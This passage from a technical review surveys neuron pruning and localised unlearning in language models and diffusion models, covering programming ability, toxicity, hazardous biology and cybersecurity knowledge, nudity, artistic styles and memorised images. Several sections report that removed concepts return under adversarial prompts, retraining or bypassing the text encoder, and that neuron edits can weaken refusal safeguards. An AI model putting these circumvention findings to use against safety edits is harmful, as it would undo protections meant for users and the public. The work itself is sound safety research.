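| Common short words | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| French | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

If each step prunes two neurons, the first step removes the indentation and bracket neurons. If the other activations stay the same, the second step removes the "return" neuron and the one with very large activations, which the model may need for every kind of text. The score depends only on how a neuron's activity divides between the two sets, not on how much the neuron matters overall.

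In a real model, the other activations do change, and other components may do some of what the pruned neurons did. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore recalculated the scores after every step. Pruning the same number of neurons all at once worked about as well at first, but later the model sometimes got better at code as they removed more neurons. In the main experiments, they pruned 2% of the MLP neurons per step (about 10,500 in Pythia-6.9B) for 50 steps, until none were left.

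### How much general ability it costs

Pochinkov and Schoots tested three sizes each of OPT, Pythia and Galactica, a family that Meta trained on scientific text. The sizes ranged from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also tested RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words. In every model, removing the neurons used more for code hurt next-token accuracy on code more than on the Pile.

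When pruning had cut OPT-6.7B's code accuracy by 35% of its original value, accuracy on the Pile had dropped by 5%. When code accuracy was down 80%, Pile accuracy was down 20%. The drop on code was seven times as large as the drop on the Pile at the first point but only four times as large at the second, so the neurons pruned later were less specialised. The separation looks better when measured by perplexity, which rose 64-fold on code but only doubled on the Pile.

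A 20% loss of general accuracy is still severe. A model that started at 50% would fall to 40%, and Mistral lost about the same 10 points when a random half of its attention neurons were ablated. Selective pruning can remove part of a broad skill with little damage to other abilities, but removing most of the skill damages many of them.

The collateral damage also depends on what the model should keep. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping ordinary text, presumably because Python has more in common with other code than code has with ordinary text. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) treats this overlap and the location of the knowledge in the model as separate sources of difficulty. At the other extreme, when Pochinkov and Schoots removed the class "rocket" from an image classifier,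 accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes slipped from 89.8% to 89.4%.

Smaller language models were less separable, which is consistent with the superposition argument. But Pythia was also less separable than OPT and Galactica models of similar size, so the number of neurons can't fully explain the differences.

### MLP neurons against attention neurons

Attention layers have neurons too, in a looser sense. Pochinkov and Schoots treated each coordinate of an attention head's output as a neuron, measured just before the head adds that output to the residual stream. To compare the two kinds of neuron, they found the pruning step with the largest gap between the percentage drops in code accuracy and Pile accuracy.

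| Model | Largest gap, MLP neurons | Largest gap, attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Pruning MLP neurons separated code from other text better than pruning attention neurons in every model except Pythia, where the two worked equally well. Pruning whole attention heads did much worse than either.

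Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout explains the exception. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and Pythia is the only one of these four models trained without it. They had expected the opposite effect, since a network that can't rely on any one neuron should learn backups, which would make a skill harder to remove. They therefore proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it rests on a single model family that also differs from the others in its data and design. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without dropout.

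The best statistic also depended on the task. When Pochinkov and Schoots reversed the experiment, pruning to keep the model's ability on code and remove its ability on other text, $I_{\text{abs}}$ was no longer the best, and some ways of pruning attention neurons did worse than pruning at random.

Pochinkov and Schoots also tried the method on toxic comments. In Llama 2 7B, one step that removed 0.5% of MLP neurons and 0.5% of attention neurons cut the share of toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%. But after two such steps, the MMLU score dropped to zero and perplexity rose from about 8 to over 100,000. Pruning attention neurons alone never caused this. They suspect that the second step deleted a few MLP neurons with very large activations, like the fourth neuron in the invented ranking. Exempting any neuron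 above some level of activity on the retain set might prevent such a collapse.

### Are the chosen neurons the ones that matter?

A high score shows that a neuron is more active on code, which is only correlational evidence that the model needs it for code. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested several scoring methods by deleting the units each method ranked lowest and, separately, those it ranked highest. If a method is good, the first deletion should do almost no harm and the second should do severe damage. The units were single rows of weights. Some of these rows are the weights through which MLP neurons read the residual stream, but others are parts of attention layers or MLP outputs.

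The researchers compared scores based on activation or weight size against two attribution methods, which estimate how much each row contributes to the model's prediction. The table shows the results of deleting the 30% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B that each score ranked least important. Stability is the correlation between a ranking based on 8 sample texts and one based on 128.

| Score | Stability | Perplexity after deletion |
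|---|---|---|
| Average absolute activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Weight size times activation | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Relevance propagation (attribution) | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients (attribution) | 0.965 | 98 |
| Both attribution methods combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The attribution methods also did better in the other four models, which had 1 to 12 billion parameters. Even a perplexity of 66 is far worse than an intact model's, so pruning 30% of the rows by any of these five rankings badly damaged the model.

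The two most stable rankings did the most damage. A score can rank rows the same way on any sample of text and still rank them wrongly. For example, a row with small, steady activations would always rank near the bottom, even if later layers multiply its output by large weights.

This result is relevant to selective pruning, although the tests differ. Pochinkov and Schoots preferred average absolute activation, but Eswar and colleagues used it to rank overall importance on one set of text, without a ratio. Their result undermines the assumption behind the ratio's denominator, that the model doesn't need a neuron for ordinary text if the neuron has little activity on it. It doesn't show that a neuron with a score of 12 is irrelevant to code.

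In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose deletion makes chat models refuse more harmful requests. With those rows deleted, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81% of hateful requests. It refused 27% when they instead deleted the same number of random rows from each layer, so the choice of rows within a layer mattered. Deleting the rows chosen by either of the two attribution methods increased refusals, although only about 6% to 11% of the top rows from one method were also among the top rows from the other.

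A successful edit therefore doesn't show that only the deleted neurons could have produced the effect. These edits weren't very precise either. They raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound harmful from 30% to between 57% and 88%, and lowered its score on arithmetic word problems by 22 to 34 points. Neuron edits can also weaken a model's safeguards.

### Searching the weights for a topic

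The scores described so far require running the model on examples. Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, searched the weights directly, which let them study models with up to 176 billion parameters. They looked for the MLP neurons whose reading weights were most closely aligned with the model's vector for the word "CEO". They then set those weights to zero and asked the model to name the chief executives of large American companies.

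As controls, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons and also tested an unrelated subject, the capitals of countries. The table shows accuracy after removing 2% of the neurons.

| Model | CEOs, chosen neurons | CEOs, random neurons | Capitals, chosen neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (355M) | 41% | 83% | 88% |
| OPT-1.3B | 19% | 87% | 98% |
| OPT-6.7B | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 14% | 76% | 71% |
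| OPT-66B | 24% | 90% | 82% |
| Bloom-176B | 15% | 87% | 99% |

Removing the chosen neurons hurt performance on CEO questions far more in every model, with no clear trend by model size. By contrast, removing the French neuron mattered much less in the larger Pythia model. The results may differ simply because the French experiment removed a single neuron, while this one removed a fixed share of them.

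However, a neuron that reads the direction for "CEO" may help the model interpret the question rather than store the answer. After the edit, the model might still contain the information about who runs a company but fail to retrieve it because it misinterprets the question. Rephrasing the questions without the word "CEO" would help distinguish these two explanations. The capitals test is also a limited control because, as Armengol-Estapé and colleagues acknowledge, one task may be easier to damage than the other.

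The results for toxicity were less encouraging for the larger model. Removing the 1% of output vectors closest to a set of toxic words made the OPT models less toxic, but perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 11.2 to 15.1 in the 1.3B model and from 8.6 to 64.1 in the 6.7B model. Either broad concepts share more neurons in the larger model, or an average of toxic words is a poor guide to where they are represented in that model. Choosing neurons by their reading weights had no significant effect on toxicity, which again suggests that recognising toxic language and producing it involve different neurons.

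### Does editing the right place help?

Many researchers remove knowledge by training the model further instead of deleting neurons, and they update only the weights where they think the knowledge is stored. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked whether this restriction helps. They used 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, and the model had to forget a tenth of them.

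Measuring two methods once each may not show which is better. Suppose one erases 90% of the target and keeps 70% of everything else, while another erases 60% and keeps 90%. If the second ran for longer, it might match or outperform the first. Lee and colleagues therefore measured forgetting and retention throughout training and calculated the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means a better trade-off.

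They first tested three published ways of finding the relevant neurons. For each one, they trained only the 10% of output vectors that it ranked highest. Training a random 10% gave a better trade-off than any of the three methods. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random vectors scored 0.529, against 0.491 to 0.525 for the top-ranked ones. In OLMo-2-7B, they scored 0.582, against 0.508 to 0.542.

Perhaps those methods had just picked the wrong neurons. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues created models in which they knew the right answer:

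1. They trained a model on the facts it should keep, updating all of its weights.
2. They picked a random 10% of the output vectors and trained the facts to be forgotten into those vectors alone.
3. They then removed these facts by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

Four training methods, two models and two measures gave 16 comparisons. Training the vectors that held the facts did better in nine and worse in seven, and no difference came close to statistical significance. Each result averages only five runs, so the comparisons could have missed a small benefit, but they showed no sign of the large one the approach assumes.

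Training can cancel a stored fact from somewhere else in the model. Suppose one output vector adds (3, 0) to the residual stream whenever a question mentions a certain author. Another neuron that fires on the same questions can learn to add (−3, 0). The model then behaves as if the fact were gone, although the original vector hasn't changed. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports something similar for real knowledge. Existing training methods barely changed the vectors that encode a concept, while directly ablating those vectors removed the knowledge.

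So choosing the right neurons probably matters more for pruning than for training. Deleting a neuron removes only what that neuron did, so deleting a random neuron unrelated to the target can't cancel anything. The random controls in the CEO and refusal experiments support this.

Training may also remove a fact more thoroughly when it changes the weights that store it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They then measured how well the size or direction of each weight's change during removal identified the weights holding those details, using the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, existing removal methods scored at most 0.515, while a method given the right weights scored 0.915. That method also kept more of the other facts, and fewer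 of the removed email addresses came back after further training.

These results don't directly contradict those of Lee and colleagues, because the experiments differ in two ways. Boglioni and colleagues stored the facts to forget and the facts to keep in separate weights, so an edit confined to the weights for the facts to forget could hardly affect the others. Their informed method also used a different training objective from the methods it was compared with, so its advantage may not come from location alone. For phone numbers and driving licences, the best uninformed method resisted further training as well as the informed one.

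Another possibility is that the best place to edit knowledge differs from where it is stored. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted 36 facts in known sets of weights. A score identified the set storing each fact almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981, but that set was the better one to edit for only 17 facts. For 35 of the 36, the better choice was a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights.

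Qian and colleagues instead rank neurons by what a small training step on each one's output vector would do:

$$s = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R, e_P, 0)}{|e_N| + \varepsilon}$$

Here $e_F$ is the predicted forgetting, $e_R$ and $e_P$ are the predicted damage to retained knowledge and to other protected behaviour, and $e_N$ is the predicted effect on neutral text. Suppose the denominator is 1 and $e_P$ is 0. A neuron with $e_F = 5$ and $e_R = 4$ scores 1, while one with $e_F = 3$ and $e_R = 0.5$ scores 2.5. The second is the better neuron to edit, even though the first has higher predicted forgetting.

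A version of this method that can also revise its selection during training beat other ways of selecting neurons in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several margins were close to zero. The selection depended heavily on the training objective. Even two similar objectives shared only about a quarter of their selected neurons, which is evidence against the idea that each fact has one correct set.

The right location also depends on the stage of processing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) targets the MLP layers where a model looks up a fact, rather than the later components that extract it for the answer, because other components could still extract a fact left in the residual stream.

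### How much of the model to edit

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, measured how the trade-off changes as an edit covers more of the model. They removed dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. To choose which weights to edit, they swapped activations between dangerous questions and matched harmless ones, then looked for the parts of the model where the swap changed the answer most. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores about 25%.

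| Share of weights open to editing | Accuracy on dangerous questions | General performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 41.2% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 38.8% | 91.8% |

Pruning the first 1% of neurons caused most of the forgetting. Increasing this to 5% lowered accuracy by another 2.4 points and general performance by 4.3 points. As with code, the last part of a capability is the hardest to remove without harming general performance, and accuracy remained well above chance even after the larger edit.

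The knowledge was only partly concentrated. The top 20% of the components that Das and Roy examined accounted for 47% to 58% of the total effect, depending on the model. Their method still preserved more general performance than training all the weights to a similar level of forgetting (95.8% against 87.4% in Qwen3-8B). Some of this advantage may come from another part of the method, which removes from each update the directions that would affect general performance most.

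### Changing a neuron only within a range

Choosing neurons more carefully doesn't solve the problem of polysemantic neurons. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, proposed a remedy that leaves such neurons alone most of the time. They noticed that a neuron's values for each concept often form a rough bell curve, and that the curves for different concepts may sit in different places. They therefore set a neuron to zero only when its value $h$ falls in the range typical of the unwanted concept:

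$$\mu - 2.5\,\sigma \;\le\; h \;\le\; \mu + 2.5\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values for that concept.

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 6 on sports articles, −4 on business articles and 5 on science articles, each with a standard deviation of 1. To remove sports, the method zeroes activations between 3.5 and 8.5. Business articles almost never produce activations in that range, so they are almost unaffected, whereas zeroing the whole neuron would have affected them all. But about 93% of science articles produce activations in the range, and those are zeroed too. The method helps only when the distributions are far enough apart, and Haider and colleagues found some neurons whose distributions overlapped completely.

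They tested it on models that sort texts into categories, such as four news topics or 14 types of encyclopedia article. For each category, they compared zeroing the most active neurons entirely with zeroing them only within the range. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and task | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Others, whole neuron | Others, range |
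|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, article types | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, article types | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Accuracy on the target category fell about equally whether ranges or whole neurons were removed, but accuracy on the other categories fell less with ranges. In GPT-2, the side effects on article types almost vanished with ranges, while in Llama they remained so large that neither method was selective. Accuracy doesn't capture some of the harm. On news topics, GPT-2's confidence in the correct answer for the other categories fell more with ranges (22.3 points) than with whole neurons (16.3).

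Haider and colleagues edited 50% of the neurons in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama, far more than in most attempts to remove one concept. They used "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the model's hidden state near the end of the network. The method may suit MLP neurons less well. Their activations tend to cluster near zero with occasional high values instead of following a bell curve, and two concepts that both activate a neuron strongly could easily share a range. A range edit also has to check every value while the model runs. Pruning permanently changes the weights, but anyone who has the weights of a range-edited model can undo the edit by leaving out the check.

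## Image generators: pruning nudity, artistic styles and objects

Programming was hard to remove cleanly because it overlaps with many other skills. In image generators, researchers have tried to remove narrower concepts, such as nudity, one painter's style or one kind of object. ConceptPrune removed all three by setting about 0.12% of a model's weights to zero. Later studies found more side effects than the original tests showed, especially when they removed several concepts at once.

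The generators in these studies are diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise added to training images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often over 50 steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers use these vectors to guide every step. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the open model used in most of the experiments, also has 16 feed-forward layers, which work like the MLP layers of a language model.

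### How ConceptPrune chooses weights

Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025), in *ConceptPrune*, adapted a score that other researchers had developed for shrinking language models. The method has six steps and needs no training:

1. Write pairs of prompts with and without the concept, such as "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" and "a cat", or "a photo of a naked man" and "a photo of a man".
2. Run both sets of prompts from the same starting noise and record the activations in the feed-forward layers.
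3. Score every weight in each layer's second matrix, which turns the activations into the layer's output:
$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert h_j\rVert$$
Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to output coordinate $i$, and $\lVert h_j\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the neuron's squared activations.
4. For each output coordinate, take the $k$% of weights that score highest on the concept prompts, and keep only those that score lower on the reference prompts.
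5. Do this at each of the first nine or ten denoising steps, and combine the selections.
6. Set every selected weight to zero.

The "skilled neurons" that Chavhan and colleagues select are individual weights in the second feed-forward matrix, not whole neurons. Each weight is one coordinate of a neuron's output vector, so zeroing it stops the neuron from affecting that coordinate of the layer's output, but the neuron still affects the others.

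Suppose four neurons feed one output coordinate, and $k$ is 50. The numbers are invented.

| Neuron | Weight | Activation size, concept | Activation size, reference | Score, concept | Score, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 20 | 22 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 15 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The weights from neurons 1 and 2 have the two highest concept scores. Of these, only the weight from neuron 1 scores higher with the concept than without it, so ConceptPrune removes that weight. Neuron 4 is five times as active with the concept as without it, and it would rank first by the ratio that Pochinkov and Schoots used to remove programming ability. ConceptPrune keeps its weight because the weight is too small to affect this output much.

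The same weight appears in both scores, so the comparison in step 4 depends only on whether the neuron is more active with the concept, even slightly. The method can therefore remove a large weight from a neuron that is highly active on every prompt because the neuron is 1% more active on nudes.

Chavhan and colleagues set $k$ to 1 for nudity and 2 for styles and objects. Using fewer denoising steps left some of the concept in place, while using more than ten visibly damaged the images. They suggest that styles and object shapes form early in denoising and fine detail later.

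### Results for nudity, styles and objects

For each concept, the method pruned less than 3% of the weights in the second feed-forward matrices. Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising network has about 860 million weights, so 0.12% of them is about a million.

Chavhan and colleagues tested the removal of nudity on 4,703 prompts from a collection that tends to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged images from 796 prompts before pruning and 47 afterwards, a drop of 94.1%. Two established methods that edit the cross-attention layers reduced the number by 88% and 85.6%.

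For styles, they chose five painters and wrote 50 prompts for each, naming a painting and the artist. They used CLIP to score how well each image matched its prompt, and the average score fell from 42.1 to 26.9 after pruning. This is an imperfect measure of style, because the score also falls if the model keeps the brushwork but no longer draws the painting's scene.

For objects, they removed one of ten classes at a time, such as churches, golf balls or petrol pumps, and used an image classifier to identify the results. The classifier recognised the removed object in 1.7% of images on average and the other nine in 85.9%. When they removed the English springer, a breed of dog, a few related breeds disappeared too. The accuracy on the other nine classes doesn't measure this damage, because none of them is a dog.

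Image quality fell slightly. After a style was removed, the average match between images and ordinary captions dropped from 31.3 to 29.9. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images as a group are from real photographs, rose from 14.5 to 16.9.

Chavhan and colleagues also reversed the selection, pruning weights that scored higher on the reference prompts than on the Van Gogh prompts. In their examples, the object disappeared and the style remained. This is a good check that the method doesn't simply weaken the model, although they showed a few images and did not measure the effect. In an earlier version, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) used the method to change the gender of people in pictures of 35 professions. Removing "male" or "female" weights succeeded 87% of the time, but sometimes the person vanished from the picture.

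Other researchers had designed prompts to get past concept removal, and ConceptPrune generally did better on them than other quick methods. But in the hardest test, nudity reappeared in 64.8% of cases, while the classifier ranked Van Gogh's style first in only 2.4%. Three methods that retrain the whole denoising network kept the figure for nudity between 11% and 22%. A model that rarely draws a removed concept on ordinary prompts may therefore still be able to draw it.

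### Removing several concepts at once

The simplest way to remove several concepts is to prune every weight selected for any of them. *Forget-It-All* (Deng, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested ConceptPrune this way on five of the ten objects. After pruning, the classifier recognised the removed objects in only 2.7% of images. It recognised the other five in just over half, down from 94% before pruning, and one of them, the petrol pump, in only 22.5%.

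Forget-It-All, the method that Deng and colleagues propose instead, also prunes weights in the second feed-forward matrix. It multiplies a score like ConceptPrune's by a measure of how closely the neuron's activations line up with the output they feed into. A weight's score for a concept is then

$$\max(0,\; \mu_c - \mu_b - \sigma_b)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_b$ are its average scores with and without the concept, and $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation without it. A weight that averages 5 with the concept and 4 without it scores zero if its usual variation is 1 or more. ConceptPrune could prune the same weight, since it accepts any increase.

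The method then lists the weights for each concept separately and compares the lists. Deng and colleagues call the weights that appear on most lists "concept-agnostic neurons" and leave them in place, reasoning that they support image generation in general. When removing ten objects, they selected 207,571 weights in total and varied how many lists a weight had to appear on to be kept.

| Weights spared | Number spared | Removed objects recognised | Match with ordinary captions |
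|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.6% | 28.32 |
| On at least 8 of 10 lists | 127 | 1.7% | 29.12 |
| On at least 6 of 10 | 1,348 | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| On at least 4 of 10 | 6,014 | 5.2% | 29.78 |

The unedited model scored 31.42 on ordinary captions, so sparing 127 weights recovered about a quarter of the drop in score. Sparing 1,348 recovered over a third and hardly affected the removal. Sparing the same number of weights chosen at random from the lists would show how much of this benefit depends on which weights are spared.

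The prompts may explain why the lists overlap. Both methods compare prompts such as "a parachute in a garden" with "a garden". The first prompt adds a parachute, but like the prompts for every other class, it also adds a foreground object. A weight that helps the model draw any foreground object could therefore appear on all ten lists. Comparing "a parachute in a garden" with "a bicycle in a garden" would better separate weights specific to parachutes from weights used for any foreground object.

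Forget-It-All still made the model worse at generating objects it was meant to keep. When it removed five objects, the classifier recognised the other five in about three quarters of images, down from 94% originally but well above ConceptPrune's result. Deng and colleagues judge image quality acceptable with up to about 45 objects removed and expect it to deteriorate as the number reaches the hundreds.

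Deng and colleagues also found ConceptPrune less effective against nudity than its developers had. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced the number of exposed body parts detected from 718 to 94, a drop of 87%, while Forget-It-All reduced it to 37. These figures don't directly contradict the 94.1%, because they count body parts instead of images, and armpits and bellies made up 40% of the original total. But both teams also report how much ConceptPrune reduced nude images on one set of prompts designed to get past removal. Chavhan and colleagues give 85.2% and Deng and colleagues 59.8%, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the details of the test.

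### Are styles easier to remove than objects?

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, found a sharp difference between a style and an object. Their method, TRuST, looks for "concept neurons" in the cross-attention layers by selecting the weights where a small change would most affect how well the image matches the prompt. Before any training, they tried switching off the selected units.

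Switching off 23 units for "Van Gogh" removed his style but also altered unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man. Switching off all 14 units for "dog" did not stop the model from drawing dogs. Mansi and colleagues conclude that the units for Van Gogh also carry other concepts, as polysemantic neurons do, and that information about dogs is spread across the network.

The evidence is a small number of example images for one style and one object. The paper defines a concept neuron as a single weight but describes setting its activation to zero, so it is unclear exactly what was switched off. The 14 units are also very few compared with the roughly one million weights that ConceptPrune removes.

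The choice of layer probably also matters. Chavhan and colleagues applied their pruning method to different parts of Stable Diffusion. The table shows their results averaged over five painters and four objects. Lower is better in the first two result columns.

| Weights pruned | Match with style prompts | Removed objects recognised | Drop in nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward matrix | 26.9 | 2.2% | 94.1% |
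| First feed-forward matrix | 29.9 | 32.8% | 67.8% |
| Cross-attention values | 29.4 | 29.4% | 46.2% |
| Text encoder | 31.1 | 24.0% | 9.1% |

Cross-attention values are the vectors that carry the prompt's content into the image. Pruning them lowered the style score from 42.1 to 29.4, most of the way to the best result, but the classifier still recognised the removed objects in almost a third of images. In Deng and colleagues' test with ten objects, pruning the same part left 73.4% recognisable, compared with 1.9% for the second feed-forward matrix. The dogs may therefore have survived because the team looked in a part of the network where pruning works poorly for objects.

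When researchers prune the feed-forward layers, styles don't seem easier to remove than objects. The recommended settings for Forget-It-All select up to 0.7% of a layer's weights for seven of the ten objects and 3% for the other three. They select 2% for four of the painters and 3% for Van Gogh. By this measure, Van Gogh's style, which 23 cross-attention units seemed to control, is as hard to remove as those three objects.

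A style can also be hard to separate from the things an artist painted. Mansi and colleagues then trained the selected weights, reselecting them after every update because the most influential ones kept changing. On 300 prompts for objects in Van Gogh's style, the style score fell from 0.883 to 0.183. The score for the requested objects also fell, from 0.933 to 0.817, mainly for flowers, trees and other natural subjects. Van Gogh painted these often, so the model may have learned to associate them with his style.

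### Where is a memorised image?

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly when given its original caption, whatever noise they start from. Removing one such image differs from removing a concept, because a model that can no longer copy a particular photograph of a car should still be able to draw cars. But if a small set of weights can store a concept, an even smaller set might store a single image.

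In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) reported that it often does. They studied 500 captions of memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and looked for neurons in the cross-attention values. Unlike MLP neurons, these neurons do not form a privileged basis.

The NeMo method first switches off neurons whose activation on a memorised caption is at least five standard deviations from their average on ordinary captions. If the model still seems to be copying a training image, NeMo lowers this threshold and adds the most active neurons in each layer. To detect copying, it compares the first denoising step from different starting noises, since a memorised caption pushes the model towards the same image each time. Once the copying stops, NeMo switches neurons back on, first by layer and then one at a time, and keeps off only those needed to prevent copying.

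Exact copying depended on a median of four neurons per image, and on a single neuron for 28 captions. Partial copying, such as reproducing the layout of a product photo, depended on a median of 21. Switching the neurons off reduced the similarity between exact copies and their originals from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where anything above 0.7 counts as a copy. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers only reduced it to 0.80. Image quality on ordinary captions hardly changed, even with 750 neurons off.

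A few of the neurons were linked to more than one image. Two neurons in the first cross-attention layer, one associated with people and one with podcast covers, together accounted for 17% of the captions with exact copies.

In *Finding Dori* (2025), Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues challenged the idea that memorisation is local. Several of them had worked on NeMo. They pruned the model and checked whether inputs other than the original caption could still produce the memorised image. They also tested a method that uses the same kind of score as ConceptPrune to choose which feed-forward weights to prune. They counted a memorised image as reproduced if at least one of ten attempts copied it.

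| Edit | Copied from the original caption | Copied from other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Pruning feed-forward weights | 0% | 72% |
| Retraining all weights | – | 2% |

A thorough enough search for inputs can make a diffusion model produce almost any image, so these results need a control. The same search reproduced at most 2% of images that the model had not memorised, which is strong evidence that the memorised images were still in the pruned models. Results were similar for Stable Diffusion 2.0, where the rate of copies from other inputs was 100% after NeMo and 53% after feed-forward pruning.

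Kowalczuk and colleagues gave three further reasons to doubt that memorisation is local. First, 100 inputs that produced the same image were scattered widely across the space of possible inputs. Second, the activations for these inputs differed about as much as those for captions of different images. Third, both pruning methods selected different weights for different starting inputs. For feed-forward pruning, the overlap between two selections was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo it was above 0.8 in most layers, partly because NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers, which counted as perfect agreement. In the first layer, where NeMo found most of its neurons, the overlap was only about 0.6.

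These findings rule out a small set of neurons that every input needs in order to produce the image, at least in the layers that the two methods prune. They are weaker evidence that the image is spread across the whole network, because many different inputs could lead to the same stored pattern. The comparison of activations also covered only the first denoising step, so it would miss activations that become similar in later steps.

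The success of retraining doesn't show where an image was stored either, because changing all the weights can remove it from anywhere in the model. Stronger pruning provides better evidence. When Kowalczuk and colleagues pruned 10% of the feed-forward weights instead of 1%, the copies disappeared, but the model's other images became much worse. Repeating NeMo with newly found inputs did not stop the copying at all.

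The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hintersdorf and colleagues had cautioned that the neurons they identified trigger the copying, while other parts of the network carry it out. Switching off four neurons can break the link between a caption and its image. That may be enough for a service that accepts only text prompts, but not for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can bypass the text encoder.

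## Place names: how pruned models learn a concept again

Adapting an edited model to a new task involves further training, which can bring back a removed concept. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned the neurons most associated with place names from three small language models and then retrained the models. One model almost regained its original accuracy after two passes through the retraining data. But those data were full of place names, so the model may have learned the concept from scratch instead of recovering something that survived the pruning.

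### Ranking and pruning the neurons

The models' task was to find the names in news articles and label each one as a person, a place, an organisation or something else. Lo and colleagues used DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. They trained each model for three epochs on articles containing 7,140 labelled place names. (They give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but their results list only 12 layers, which matches the smallest version, with 124 million.)

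A neuron in this study is one coordinate of the vector that a layer passes on, not a hidden unit of an MLP. DistilBERT has 5,376 of them, 768 at each of seven levels numbered 0 to 6. To rank the neurons, the researchers compared each one's average activation on place names with its average on other words:

$$r_i = \big|\,\bar z_i(\text{places}) - \bar z_i(\text{other words})\,\big|$$

A neuron that averages 0.2 on places and 1.7 on other words scores 1.5. One that averages 1.0 on places and 0.1 on other words scores only 0.9, although it fires mainly on places. The ranking therefore mixes neurons that detect places with neurons that fire less on places than on other words.

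Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons and set the weights of the top half to zero. The ranking has no threshold for relevance, so half of the neurons count as concept neurons even if few of them matter for place names.

### Recovery within two epochs

The table gives the average F1 over three runs for all four kinds of name together.

| Model and neurons pruned | Before | After pruning | 2 epochs of retraining | 8 epochs |
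|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

In one run, pruning DistilBERT's neurons for place names cut its F1 on place names from 0.959 to 0.049, and two epochs of retraining raised it to 0.941. When the researchers pruned the neurons for people's names instead, the F1 for people fell from 0.965 to 0.020 and recovered to 0.947.

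The pruning removed far more than place names. Before pruning, DistilBERT found 94% of all the names in the test articles, and about 30% of those names were places. If it had lost only the places, it would still have found about 66%, but it found 15%. So some of the quick recovery may be repair of general damage. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) similarly suspect that much of the loss after pruning large language models is a general failure to respond coherently, not lost knowledge.

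Removing fewer neurons can be more selective. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, specialised for mathematics or programming. Removing the 10% of MLP neurons most specific to a model's speciality destroyed its performance there, but its answers to dialogue and reading questions stayed fairly close to the original ones. They also showed that retraining restores much of the accuracy lost to pruning, but they tested this only after removing the neurons *least* relevant to the speciality. It is therefore unknown whether retraining would restore the performance lost by removing the most specific 10%.

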